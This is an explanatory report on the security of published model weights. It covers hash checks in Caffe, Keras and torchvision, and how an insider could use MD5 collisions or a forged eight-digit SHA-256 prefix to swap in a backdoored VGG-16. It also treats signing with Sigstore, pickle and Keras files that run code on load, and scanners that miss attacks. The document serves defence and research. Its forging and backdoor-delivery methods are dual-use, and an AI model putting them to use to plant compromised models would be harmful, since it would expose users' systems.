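An attacker who wants to replace a published VGG-16 file has to produce a different file with the same hash, called a second preimage. If the hash has n bits, each altered file has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching, so the attacker needs 2^n tries on average. For MD5 that is about 3.4 × 10^38. In 2009 Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki described a method about 24 times faster than guessing, which is still far too slow to be practical. SHA-1 and SHA-256 hashes are longer, and no practical method is publicly known for either.

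An attacker who can make both files needs only a collision, meaning any two files that share a hash. This takes much less work than matching the hash of a given file, because each new file could match any of the earlier ones. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k files, so for an n-bit hash a match becomes likely once k reaches roughly 2^(n/2).

Flaws in MD5 and SHA-1 further reduce the computation needed to find a collision. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced an MD5 collision in 2004, and a home computer can now produce one in seconds. In 2017 a team from Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, released two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash. Three years later Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin made a SHA-1 collision between two messages whose beginnings they had chosen freely, and estimated that repeating it would cost about $45,000. No collision is publicly known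 for SHA-256.

Collisions are mainly useful to someone who helped produce the model. Suppose a contractor for the fictional OpenVisionLab trains an ordinary VGG-16 and a backdoored one, then adds a short sequence of specially computed bytes to each file so that their MD5 hashes match. The lab tests the ordinary model, finds nothing wrong and publishes its hash. If the contractor also has access to the server, he can later swap in the backdoored file, and every user's MD5 check will pass.

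An outsider could not do this, because the lab's file would already exist. The contractor could have delivered the backdoored model in the first place, so the collision helps him only if the lab might have found the backdoor in testing.

### The checks in Caffe, Keras and torchvision

Caffe's download script compares all 40 digits of a SHA-1 hash. In a copy of Keras from April 2026, the expected hash in the VGG-16 code is 64373286793e3c8b2b4e3219cbf3544b, which has 32 digits, the length of an MD5 hash. Keras has a separate hash for the file without the fully connected layers.

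Torchvision puts the first eight digits of a file's SHA-256 hash in its name, such as bfd8deac in resnet18-bfd8deac.pth. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub* shows that the function that checks these digits computes the full hash as the file downloads, but compares only as many digits as the name contains.

| Software | Hash function | Digits checked | Average tries to match an existing file |
|---|---|---|---|
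| Caffe | SHA-1 | 40 | 1.5 × 10^48 |
| Keras | MD5, judging by the length | 32 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| torchvision | SHA-256 | first 8 | 4.3 × 10^9 |

Torchvision has by far the weakest check, even though it uses the strongest of the three hash functions. The MD5 value in Keras is still a good defence against an outsider who replaces the file, although cryptographers have advised against MD5 for years because of its collisions.

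### Forging eight digits

Eight hex digits are 32 bits, which gives 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible values. A file damaged by accident would pass torchvision's check about once in 4.3 billion times, so for accidents the check is ample. An attacker, however, can keep trying. The chance of at least one match in N tries is

1 − (1 − 2^−32)^N

which reaches 50% after about 3 billion tries and 99% after about 20 billion. The average is 4.3 billion.

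Each try needs a slightly different file that still contains the attacker's network. The attacker can easily make these files by changing the last three bits of some weights, which alters each weight by less than one part in a million, too little to affect the predictions noticeably. A 64-byte block holds 16 weights, so varying those bits in all 16 gives 2^48 versions of the file, or about 280 trillion.

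The attacker can also avoid hashing the whole file each time. An ordinary computer can process ten million blocks a second. At that rate, hashing the complete VGG-16 file 4.3 billion times would take more than a century. If the attacker varies only weights near the end of the file, the computer can save the value it reached just before them and redo only the last few blocks. With two blocks per try, the search takes about 14 minutes.

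Someone who prepares both files needs only about 82,000 tries to find two whose hashes have the same first eight digits. This takes a fraction of a second once the shared part of the calculation is done.

Torchvision downloads its weights over an encrypted connection, so an attacker would probably need access to the server to exploit this. PyTorch could make the forgery impractical by putting all 64 hash digits in the file names. This would require no new checking code, because its function already accepts names with more than eight digits.

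### Where the expected hash comes from

Even a full SHA-256 hash does not protect against an attacker who can also change the expected hash. If OpenVisionLab publishes the hash beside the download link, an intruder who controls the page can replace the file and the hash together.

Keras and torchvision include the expected hashes in their own code. Users install that code first and download the weights later from a separate server, which is a Google storage server for Keras's VGG-16 and download.pytorch.org for torchvision's models. An intruder on either server can replace the weights but cannot change the hashes already on users' computers. Renaming the file would not get around torchvision's check, because the installed code requests a specific filename and the download would fail.

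BAIR's AlexNet had the same advantage, but the models other people contributed to the Caffe zoo did not, because any hash for them was in the same gist as the download address.

Users run the framework's code, so an attacker who can alter it could harm them without touching any weights, and would hardly need to change the expected hash.

### Files that PyTorch loads unchecked

Any program can use the PyTorch function that downloads torchvision's weights. In PyTorch 2.0, the function checks the hash only if the program turns the check on. The check was compulsory until PyTorch's developers made it optional in a change titled *A few hub improvements (#25980)*, because many users had no control over the names of the files they were downloading.

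PyTorch may skip the hash check even when a program requests it. If OpenVisionLab's file is called vgg16-imagenet.pth, PyTorch loads it unchecked and without a warning, because the text between the hyphen and the dot is not made up entirely of hex digits. If the file is called vgg16-face.pth, PyTorch treats "face" as hex digits, compares them with the start of the file's hash, and rejects the file unless they happen to match, a 1 in 65,536 chance. If a program saves the download under a different name, PyTorch looks for the digits in that name instead.

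PyTorch checks a model file's hash only when it downloads the file. If its cache, the folder where it keeps earlier downloads, already contains a file with the right name, PyTorch loads that file without computing a hash. By contrast, when a user runs Caffe's script again, it recomputes the hash of the file on disk and downloads a new copy if the hash is wrong.

PyTorch saves a download as a temporary file and gives it the final name only after any hash check has succeeded. If the hash doesn't match, PyTorch deletes the file and stops with an error, so the user cannot load the rejected weights by mistake, as a Caffe user could.

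Later versions of *hub.py* still have the optional check and the unchecked cache. Both are in Debian's copy, which comes from PyTorch 2.6, and in a PyTorch copy that was circulating in May 2026.

Tampering with cached files is a concern mainly on shared computers. If a research group keeps one cache for all its members, anyone who can write to that folder can replace a model for everyone else. On a personal computer, an intruder with that much access could usually do worse things. A user can check a cached file by computing its SHA-256 hash with a standard command and comparing the first eight digits with those in the filename, or can delete the file and download it again with hash checking on.

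### The EfficientNet mismatch of 2023

Torchvision began requesting the check for its own models in version 0.16, released in October 2023. The release notes, reproduced in *pypi torchvision 0.16.0*, include the line "Downloaded weights are now sha256-validated" and mention corrected download addresses for some models. Even so, some of torchvision's official files failed the check.

In the forum thread *Hash key error while downloading pretrain model called efficientnet*, a user got a hash mismatch error when trying to load the B0 weights of EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers with sizes from B0 to B7. The expected digits in the file name were 3dd342df, but the hash of the downloaded file began with 7f5810bc.

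The wrong digits were already in version 0.11 of PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.efficientnet*, and they were still there in 0.15. Neither version checked the hash, so people could download the weights for several releases without seeing an error. PyTorch has since changed the digits in the names of eight EfficientNet files, one for each size from B0 to B7, but not in the names of four other files in the family.

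PyTorch (2023) merged a correction into torchvision's code on 11 October. The maintainer responsible explained that the old URLs still worked, but files from them would fail the check in version 0.16 "because the file names contained wrong hashes". The B0 file now has 7f5810bc in its name, which matches the hash in the forum user's error message. Its listed size and accuracy have not changed. PyTorch therefore seems to have corrected the names without changing the weights.

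Torchvision's developers probably converted the B0 file, which changed its hash, and then copied the old digits into the new name. They took the B0 to B4 weights from a collection by the programmer Ross Wightman, and B5 to B7 from another programmer's project. According to a model description on Hugging Face, Wightman's B0 file is named efficientnet_b0_ra-3dd342df.pth, which contains the same eight digits.

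Three of the four files that kept their digits fit this explanation, because torchvision's developers trained those models themselves and had no older name to copy from. They converted the fourth from weights released by Google, so not every conversion caused the mistake.

Someone could still have replaced the B0 file on PyTorch's server before October 2023, because a hash computed from the file on the server would match that file whether or not it was the original. But the copied digits make tampering unnecessary as an explanation. Anyone with Wightman's original file can test for tampering by comparing its weights with torchvision's one by one.

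Torchvision would not load the model, users reported the error, and PyTorch corrected the names within days of the release. The wrong hash on the Network in Network page, by contrast, drew no public complaint. An automatic check can expose mistakes that go unnoticed when users are left to compare a published hash themselves.

Some users still encountered the error after it was corrected. In January 2024, a forum user working through a course reported it and noted that other students had it too. A PyTorch developer could not reproduce it with version 0.16.2. Another user traced the problem to 0.16.0 and advised upgrading, having found that 0.16.1, 0.16.2 and 0.17.0 all worked. Upgrading fixes the error without disabling the hash check.

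Other users removed the check instead. One public Space on Hugging Face contains a few lines that drop the request for a check before downloading the weights. The program needs only EfficientNet-B2, but the lines replace a function that all torchvision models share, so none of the program's torchvision downloads are checked. The lines also keep the check off after an upgrade corrects the names and the check would pass.

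The Space uses the weights for transfer learning, freezing about 7.7 million of them and adding a new final layer with 4,227 trainable parameters to sort pictures into three categories. Nearly all of the finished classifier therefore comes from a file that the program no longer checks. We can't tell from one Space how many people used the same workaround, but it is short and easy to copy, and a user who pastes it in sees only that the error has gone.

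## Signatures and knowing who published a model

Anyone can compute a hash, so a matching hash cannot show who published a file. A digital signature links the file to the holder of a secret key.

The publisher's computer generates two linked numbers, a private key that the publisher keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, a program computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. To check the signature, a user's program hashes the download and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash.

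RSA, a long-established signature method, works the same way with small numbers as with large ones. Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 31. The publisher raises the hash to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is the signature:

31^7 mod 33 = 4

The user raises the signature to the power of 3, again keeps the remainder, and gets the hash back:

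4^3 mod 33 = 31

If someone had altered the file, its hash would be different and the old signature would no longer match. Making a new signature requires the private key. In this example, anyone could work out the private key from the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. A typical RSA key uses a number of at least 617 digits, which no publicly known method can factor in a practical time.

Users still have to get the right public key. If they copy it from the page that offers the file, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the key too. But a publisher can sign all its releases with one key, so users need a safe source for the key only once, whereas they need a safe source for the hash of every new file.

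### Signing a folder of files

A published model is usually several files. OpenVisionLab's VGG-16 might come with a list of labels, the settings for resizing photographs, and a readme. Someone who swaps two lines in the label file can make the network label a goldfish as a tench without changing the weights.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works on the security of open-source software, has a standard format for signing a whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts. For the lab's model, the process would be:

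1. The lab's program hashes each of the four files.
2. It writes a list of the file names, with the hash of each.
3. It signs the list, so that one signature covers all four files.
4. It saves the list and the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the list, then hashes each downloaded file and compares the result with the list.

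If an intruder edits the label file, it no longer matches the signed list. If the intruder also edits the list to match, the signature is no longer valid. The intruder could sign the new list with a different key, but that signature would fail when the user checks it against the lab's public key.

The signature protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on text models through templates and settings, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing and checking the whole release would stop the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they may want to edit the templates and settings later.

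### Why few publishers signed

In 2017, Gu and colleagues asked repositories to require signatures. Hugging Face made them optional, letting publishers sign each commit (a recorded change to a repository) with GPG, a free encryption program. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, copied 63,182 model repositories in August 2022 and found signed commits in 132, or 0.21%. Organisations could also verify themselves by showing that they controlled a web domain. Only 199 of 6,243 had done so, and two of those had a repository with signed commits.

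*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compares Hugging Face with three collections of ordinary software. These are its figures for 2023.

| Collection | Contents | Share signed | Valid share of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | packaged applications | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

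Maven Central is the only one of the four registries that requires signatures, which probably explains its lead. On Hugging Face, publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and only 296 of those signatures were valid, or one for every 6,800 commits.

The researchers could not find out why the other signatures failed. Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys, and its engineers declined to share them, so the researchers relied on the site's "verified" mark. Most people who download a model have to do the same. The mark is therefore little help if an intruder controls Hugging Face's systems.

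Problems with public keys also accounted for over 99% of the invalid signatures on Maven Central and PyPI. Some keys had expired, publishers had withdrawn others, and some were missing from the public servers where users would look for them. PyPI dropped support for these signatures in May 2023.

### How Sigstore replaces long-lived keys

Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, lets publishers sign with an account they already have, so they don't have to look after a key. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, adapted it to models. A publisher signs in five steps:

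1. The signing program generates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
2. The publisher logs in to an account, for example on GitHub, and the login provider issues a token that confirms the account's identity.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and proves that it holds the private key. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the public key to the account and expires soon afterwards.
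4. The program signs the model's list of hashes. Nobody needs the private key again.
5. Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, records the signing.

To check the model, the user enters the account and login provider they expect. The program confirms that the certificate names that account, that the log records the signing, and that the signature and hashes match the files. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this check still works after the certificate has expired.

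A thief who takes over a lab's account can still use Sigstore to sign a backdoored model. However, the signature would be recorded in a public log, where the lab could notice that it had not made it. Browser makers and certificate companies already use public logs this way for website certificates, an approach that followed a 2011 break-in at the certificate company DigiNotar. The log is useful only if publishers watch it and can warn users quickly.

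### The case for signing models

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that models need the same protection as other software. They compare training data to a program's outside components, and training to the process of building the program. Publishers can write anything in a model's description, and users have no way to check it.

Their evidence includes malware on model hubs, models posted under names resembling those of well-known organisations, and 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let thieves upload files under other people's names. They doubt that technical measures can prevent deception or stolen logins, so they aim to make misuse easier to detect. They propose that hubs sign models by default at upload, check the signatures and show users the result.

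Signing would help with only some of these problems. A criminal who uploads malware from his own account can sign it too. A signature is most useful when someone replaces a legitimate publisher's file. The leaked tokens show that this could happen, but not that it did. Meiklejohn and colleagues also suggest that hubs could confirm publishers' identities for Sigstore. That would make signing easy, but someone who stole a publisher's hub login might then be able to produce a valid signature too.

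The paper considers the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too fast, and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. It answers that hubs can introduce signing before the frameworks settle, and that signing adds little overhead. The researchers built the software they recommend, but their measurements support the claim about overhead. Their case for urgency is less convincing, since many of the attacks they list would have succeeded against signed models.

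### The time it takes to check a large file

Most of the time needed to sign a model is spent hashing its files. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 14 GB of files for Gemma 2B, a text model, in 0.88 seconds, and signing added about half a second. Hashing the 2,276 GB of files for Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes, and signing added 0.6 seconds. Checking a signature took about six milliseconds on top of the hashing.

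Their program splits a large file into chunks of 1 GB, hashes each chunk, and then hashes the list of results:

H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

Here H is the hash function, C₁ to Cₙ are the chunks, and ‖ means joining one value to the next. Several processors can then hash different chunks of a file at the same time. VGG-16 is about half a gigabyte, so an ordinary computer can hash it in about a second without splitting it.

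In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that hashing a 140 GB download as the data arrived added less than 0.1% to the time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read the whole file back from the disk.

A check at download does not detect later changes to the file on the user's disk, and PyTorch does not check the files in its cache. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, therefore want to check a model every time it loads. On an ordinary processor, this can add a long delay to each start. They report that hashing GPT2-XL, a text model with 1.6 billion weights, can take up to 26 seconds.

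Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the GPU, where they have to go anyway. One of its methods is a Merkle tree, in which the GPU hashes many small blocks at once, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value is left. Gan and Ghodsi measured speeds up to 269 times those of a CPU-based check. This comparison overstates Sentry's advantage a little, because splitting the file also makes hashing on CPUs much faster, judging by the Gemma figure.

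Sentry can also compute a separate hash for each layer, which would be useful in transfer learning. If a user freezes VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers and trains a new final layer, the resulting file no longer matches the publisher's hash. With a hash for each layer, the user could still show that the 13 frozen layers are the publisher's.

### Who signs and who checks

Google (2023) proposed signing models with Sigstore in October 2023. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that a participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 still described confirming that a model comes from its claimed author as an open problem.

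Working tools for signing models became available in 2025. Nvidia dates the signing of all its own models in NGC, its model catalogue, to March 2025 (*Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*). In April, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a signing tool developed by people at Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The OpenSSF format followed in June. The tool reached version 1.1.1 in October, which Sigstore still labels "alpha", meaning early software (*model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025).

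Model hubs have made less visible progress. Sigstore's developers designed it so that Kaggle and Hugging Face could build it in, and Kaggle staff worked on this with Meiklejohn and colleagues. Nvidia's catalogue remains the clearest example of a large collection with signed models, and Nvidia both owns the catalogue and signs the models.

A signature protects users only if someone checks it. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when a model reaches a hub, when a user puts it into an application, and when a developer uses it to make another model. Keras and torchvision compare hashes instead. Kliukovkin studied KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of computers, and found in July 2026 that users still had to arrange signature checks on downloads themselves. His study does not cover whether Hugging Face's own download program checks signatures by default.

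Kliukovkin has proposed a setting that would make KServe refuse to start a model with a missing or invalid signature. The design must reject unsigned models because an intruder who controls the server could otherwise bypass the check by deleting the signature. As long as most publishers don't sign their models, a strict check would reject most models, which is one reason such checks are hard to turn on by default. The proposal was still under review when he described it.

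### Valid signatures from the wrong publisher

Suppose a stranger imitates a lab called OpenVisionLab by opening an account called OpenVisionLabs, then signs a backdoored VGG-16. The signature is valid because the stranger did sign the file. The check fails if a user enters the real lab's identity, but passes if they copy the identity from the stranger's page.

In May 2026 a repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter showed about 244,000 downloads. The number was probably inflated, so it is poor evidence of how many people the imitation fooled. It could still have led more people to download the imitation, since most of the engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed considered popularity when choosing a model. A signature would have exposed the imitation only to users who knew which identity OpenAI signs with and checked for it.

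Even a careful user may not know whose signature to expect on one of the old image networks. Oxford, PyTorch and the Keras developers could each sign a file called VGG-16, and all three signatures would be valid.

A signature also stays valid when the file moves. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that Sigstore's log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it. A stranger can therefore repost the lab's signed model. This does no harm if the version is current, but a faulty version that the lab has withdrawn will also pass the signature check. Kliukovkin suggests checking the signed model name and version as well as the signer, but regards the problem of outdated versions as unsolved.

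Converting a model breaks the link to the original signature, even when the converter is honest. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied GGUF copies of text models, which converters usually make smaller by rounding the weights. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 contained a suitable file, and none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and compare the result.

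That score of zero is partly due to the format, which has no place to record the software environment used for the conversion. The copies are still often reproducible. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details and rebuilt seven of eight files exactly. If the person who made a copy signed it, users would learn only who made it and would still need to repeat the conversion to know that it was faithful.

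### Attested training records

An honest publisher can sign a bad model without knowing it. For example, OpenVisionLab's contractor could plant the yellow-square backdoor by adding doctored photographs to the training data, and the lab might then sign the resulting model.

An attested training record is meant to cover this earlier stage. It is a signed statement of how someone produced a model, tied to the hash of the finished file so that nobody can attach it to another model. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that the record identify the data, code, software environment, training settings and hardware, and include the times of the run and a hash of its logs. An organisation's systems would check the record before admitting a model and set aside any model with too little evidence.

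To rule out the contractor's attack, a record for the lab's VGG-16 would have to prove all of the following:

- The computer trained on the listed photographs and no others.
- It ran the listed code with the listed settings, and nobody changed the weights afterwards.
- That run produced the file the user has.
- The listed photographs and code were themselves free of tampering.

A signature on the record shows who made these claims but does not prove any of them. A contractor who writes the record can leave out the extra photographs.

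An outsider with the same data and code could repeat the training, but rounding differences between GPU runs make an exact match unlikely. Special hardware can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This could support the first three points for users who trust the hardware's maker. Zero-knowledge proofs let a trainer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none that could handle large models with proofs of a reasonable size and speed.

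A more limited system lets a trainer publish a short code that stands for the whole training set, and later prove whether a particular item was in it without revealing the rest. Preparing the code for 100 million items took 96 seconds, so ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would be no obstacle.

This would suit a photographer who wants to know whether a company trained on her picture. It is less useful against a backdoor, because a user would need a copy of the doctored photograph to check for it. The system also relies on the trainer to enter the data actually used in training, and Meiklejohn and colleagues leave enforcing this to future work.

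The last point on the list is the hardest, because a model trained on poisoned photographs is poisoned even if its training record is perfect, and someone has to inspect the data to find out. Tan and colleagues accept that their checks may miss subtle backdoors, and they have not yet tested the proposal. A record would help most if someone later found doctored photographs in a dataset, because users could look up which models had trained on it.

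Many publishers do not provide even unsigned information about how their models were trained. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 97,900 models on Hugging Face. Publishers named the training datasets for only 39% of these models and gave training settings, such as the learning rate, for 25%.

It is probably too late for signatures to establish how the classic networks were trained. If BAIR signed its AlexNet weights today, users would know that BAIR vouches for the file, but the model's readme offers no evidence about the training that an outsider could check.

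## Model files that run code when loaded

A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe to open, because it may have contained harmful code when the publisher signed it. Whether that code can run depends on the file's format and the software that reads it.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle can save almost any Python object, which made it a convenient choice for PyTorch. Torchvision's .pth files for AlexNet, VGG and Inception all use it. Such a file is typically a ZIP archive containing the network's weights and a short pickle file with instructions for reassembling them.

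As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, explain, a pickle file is a list of instructions, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. For VGG-16's first layer, the instructions amount to this:

1. Find the PyTorch function that builds a grid of numbers.
2. Give that function the location of the layer's 1,728 weights and their arrangement, which is 64 filters of 3×3 across three colours.
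3. Call the function and keep the resulting grid under the layer's name.

Whoever makes the file chooses which functions Python calls. The ordinary interpreter accepts nearly any function on the computer, including those that run system commands. An attacker can add a call to one of these and leave the other instructions unchanged, so the network still loads and classifies photographs as usual.

The added code has the same access to the computer as the user who opened the file. Testing the model's accuracy does not protect the user, who has to load the model before testing it. Security researchers have warned about pickle since at least 2011.

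### Code inside Keras models

Keras can save a model's weights together with a description of its layers. It builds most layers from its own installed code, but a Lambda layer lets developers insert their own Python, such as a line that rescales pixel values. Keras stores a compiled copy of that Python in the model file, so a downloaded model can contain code written by a stranger.

Keras 2.13 introduced a "safe mode" that blocks such code from loading unless the user turns the setting off. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, looked for ways around it. They found three flaws in Keras and three in Skops, a library for saving a different kind of model. All six allowed a model file to run an attacker's code.

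The newer .keras files describe the layers in JSON, which can name a Python function that Keras would then find and call. Many people consider this plain-text format harmless. Another flaw was simpler to exploit. When a user loaded a file in the older .h5 format with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting and gave no warning.

Keras has fixed all three flaws, the last in version 3.11.3. But Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to count as a security barrier.

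The setting's name seems to reassure people. In a small study, Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. With safe mode off, the average comfort rating was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 people worried that the file might run code. With it on, the average was 7.8, and eight people worried.

Keras's own VGG-16 and Inception-v3 downloads are .h5 files that hold only weights. The layers come from the Keras code already on the user's computer, so there is no Lambda layer to load. A .h5 file from another source might hold a complete model with the same file extension.

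### Code that arrives with the weights

Some publishers design layers that no standard library contains, so they put the Python code for those layers in the model's repository, next to the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, runs this code only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code to true. Setting the option does not trigger any check of the code, which can then do whatever the user could do on that computer.

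*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted the repositories with custom loading code on five hubs.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
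| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The researchers identified custom code on the three large hubs by tags and file names. Some of the models they counted may load without it, so the counts are probably a little high. The PyTorch Hub figure matters more to users of image networks than its size suggests, because many models there are for vision.

Siddiq and colleagues also ran four analysis programs on the code. One, Bandit, reported weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, mostly minor programming habits. A malware-pattern search matched 7.0%, but most of the matches were to an uncommon file type, and the researchers do not regard these matches as clear evidence of malware. The results show how much unreviewed code people run but provide little evidence of how much of it is hostile.

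Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs that scanned uploads automatically. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand. None of the hubs provided a full sandbox, an environment where a model's code could run without access to the rest of the computer.

In roughly 600 developer discussions, the researchers found some people who thought trust_remote_code only allowed a program to read a model's descriptive data, and others who confused it with choosing a particular version of a repository. Choosing a version does make the setting safer to use. A user who has read the code can request exactly that version, and later changes by the publisher, or by someone who has stolen the publisher's account, will not reach the user's computer.

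In late July 2026 the security company Zafran disclosed three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. According to The Hacker News, a specially prepared repository could run its own code even with trust_remote_code off. Diffusers fetched a model in two stages and checked for custom code only in the first, so code that appeared after the check ran without the user's permission.

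Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released in early May, almost three months before Zafran published its analysis. Users of older versions remain exposed. The library had more than 8.1 million downloads in July. The flaws affect the loading of custom pipelines, the code that controls how a model's parts work together, so they don't affect someone who only downloads VGG-16 through torchvision.

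### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each grid of numbers, and the numbers fill the rest of the file. For VGG-16's first layer, the entry would give a shape of 64×3×3×3 and a range of 6,912 bytes, four for each of the 1,728 weights. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file does not run code from it.

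Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, sorted 15 model formats by whether a file could carry code. They rated pickle and four related Python formats as insecure. They placed four TensorFlow and Keras formats, including .h5, in the middle because only certain features of these formats can run code or reach the user's files. They knew of no way to put runnable code in the other six, which include safetensors, GGUF and ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks.

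Caffe is not on their list. Its weights files contain numbers and layer settings, stored as protocol buffers, a general format for structured data that ONNX also uses. The separate description of the layers can specify a layer written in Python, which Caffe will run if that feature is switched on and the code is on the user's computer. BAIR's AlexNet has no Python layer.

| File | What it contains | Can the format carry code? |
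|---|---|---|
| safetensors copy of any of the networks | numbers and a list of grids | no |
| Caffe's AlexNet | numbers and layer settings | no, but the layer description can call for Python code |
| Keras's VGG-16 and Inception-v3 (.h5) | numbers only | yes, if a file holds a complete model with a Lambda layer |
| torchvision's AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 (.pth) | numbers and pickle instructions | yes |

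The table describes what the formats allow. It does not mean that torchvision's files contain anything harmful.

Even if a format stores no code, a damaged or malicious file could do harm through a bug in the program that reads it. Independent reviewers have audited safetensors, which makes such a bug less likely. A safetensors file may also come with Python code or settings in the same repository, and using safetensors for the weights does not make those safe.

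Users can convert a pickle file to safetensors, but the converter has to load the pickle first. If the source is doubtful, it is safer to convert the file on an isolated computer that holds nothing valuable.

Pickle remains common. In July 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that more than 55% of the models they examined on Hugging Face used it in some form. Kellas and colleagues looked only at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and in March 2025 about 44.9% of those contained a pickle model. Many offered a safetensors copy too, but 29 of the hub's 100 most-downloaded models came only as pickle. Because the two studies counted different things, the lower figure is weak evidence of a decline.

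### Restricting what a pickle file can do

PyTorch can load pickle files while blocking most of the instructions the format allows. Its weights-only loading, introduced in version 1.13, limits a file to a short list of approved functions, mainly those that rebuild grids of numbers. If the file calls any other function, PyTorch stops with an error. Version 2.6 made weights-only loading the default for torch.load, PyTorch's standard loading function.

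An ordinary VGG-16 weights file needs nothing outside the approved list, but some other models do. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model would not load under the restriction. Those 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month.

Users of such models can approve extra functions one by one or turn off weights-only loading. A library can also turn it off for them. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own code because its models need functions that PyTorch does not approve. A person who loads a Flair model may never learn that the protection is missing.

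PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, replaces the single list with a separate one for each library. It works in three steps:

1. A program reads the library's source code and works out which functions its models legitimately need. This takes a median of 14 seconds per library.
2. When a user loads a model, PickleBall allows only the functions on that library's list.
3. If the file asks for any other function, PickleBall puts a harmless placeholder in its place. Loading continues, and an error follows only if something tries to use the placeholder.

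The researchers compared PickleBall with weights-only loading and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | Malicious files missed | Harmless files rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 (0%) |
| Weights-only loading | 0 (0%) | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 (0%) | 51 (20.2%) |

The scanners look for functions or actions known to be dangerous, so they miss any that are not on their lists. Restricted loading blocks everything it does not recognise, so it also rejects many harmless models.

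These rates depend heavily on the choice of test files. All 95 harmless models that weights-only loading rejected came from four of the 16 libraries. Two of the four were versions of YOLO, which finds objects in pictures, and weights-only loading blocked all 63 of their models. PickleBall loaded only 19 of the 63, mostly because the models used inconsistent names for the functions they needed. PickleBall's advantage over weights-only loading is therefore smaller for image recognition than in the overall figures.

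The scanners' true miss rates may be higher than those measured. Two scanners, one of them ModelTracer, had found 82 of the 84 malicious files in earlier searches. A file that every scanner had overlooked could not have entered the test.

The zeros in the table are not a guarantee either. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports attacks that got past ten scanners and PyTorch's weights-only loading. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find a harmful use for functions that PickleBall allows, although they knew of no such attack.

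### Scanners on the hub

Hugging Face scans every upload with a general antivirus program, a pickle scanner, and tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. The site then shows the most serious result from these scans.

Digregorio and colleagues tested these scanners, with the company's permission, by uploading 11 files several weeks after the flaws they had found became public. Of the seven malicious files, Hugging Face labelled four "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and left one unlabelled because a scan did not finish. Of the four harmless files, it labelled two "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, although the layer did nothing.

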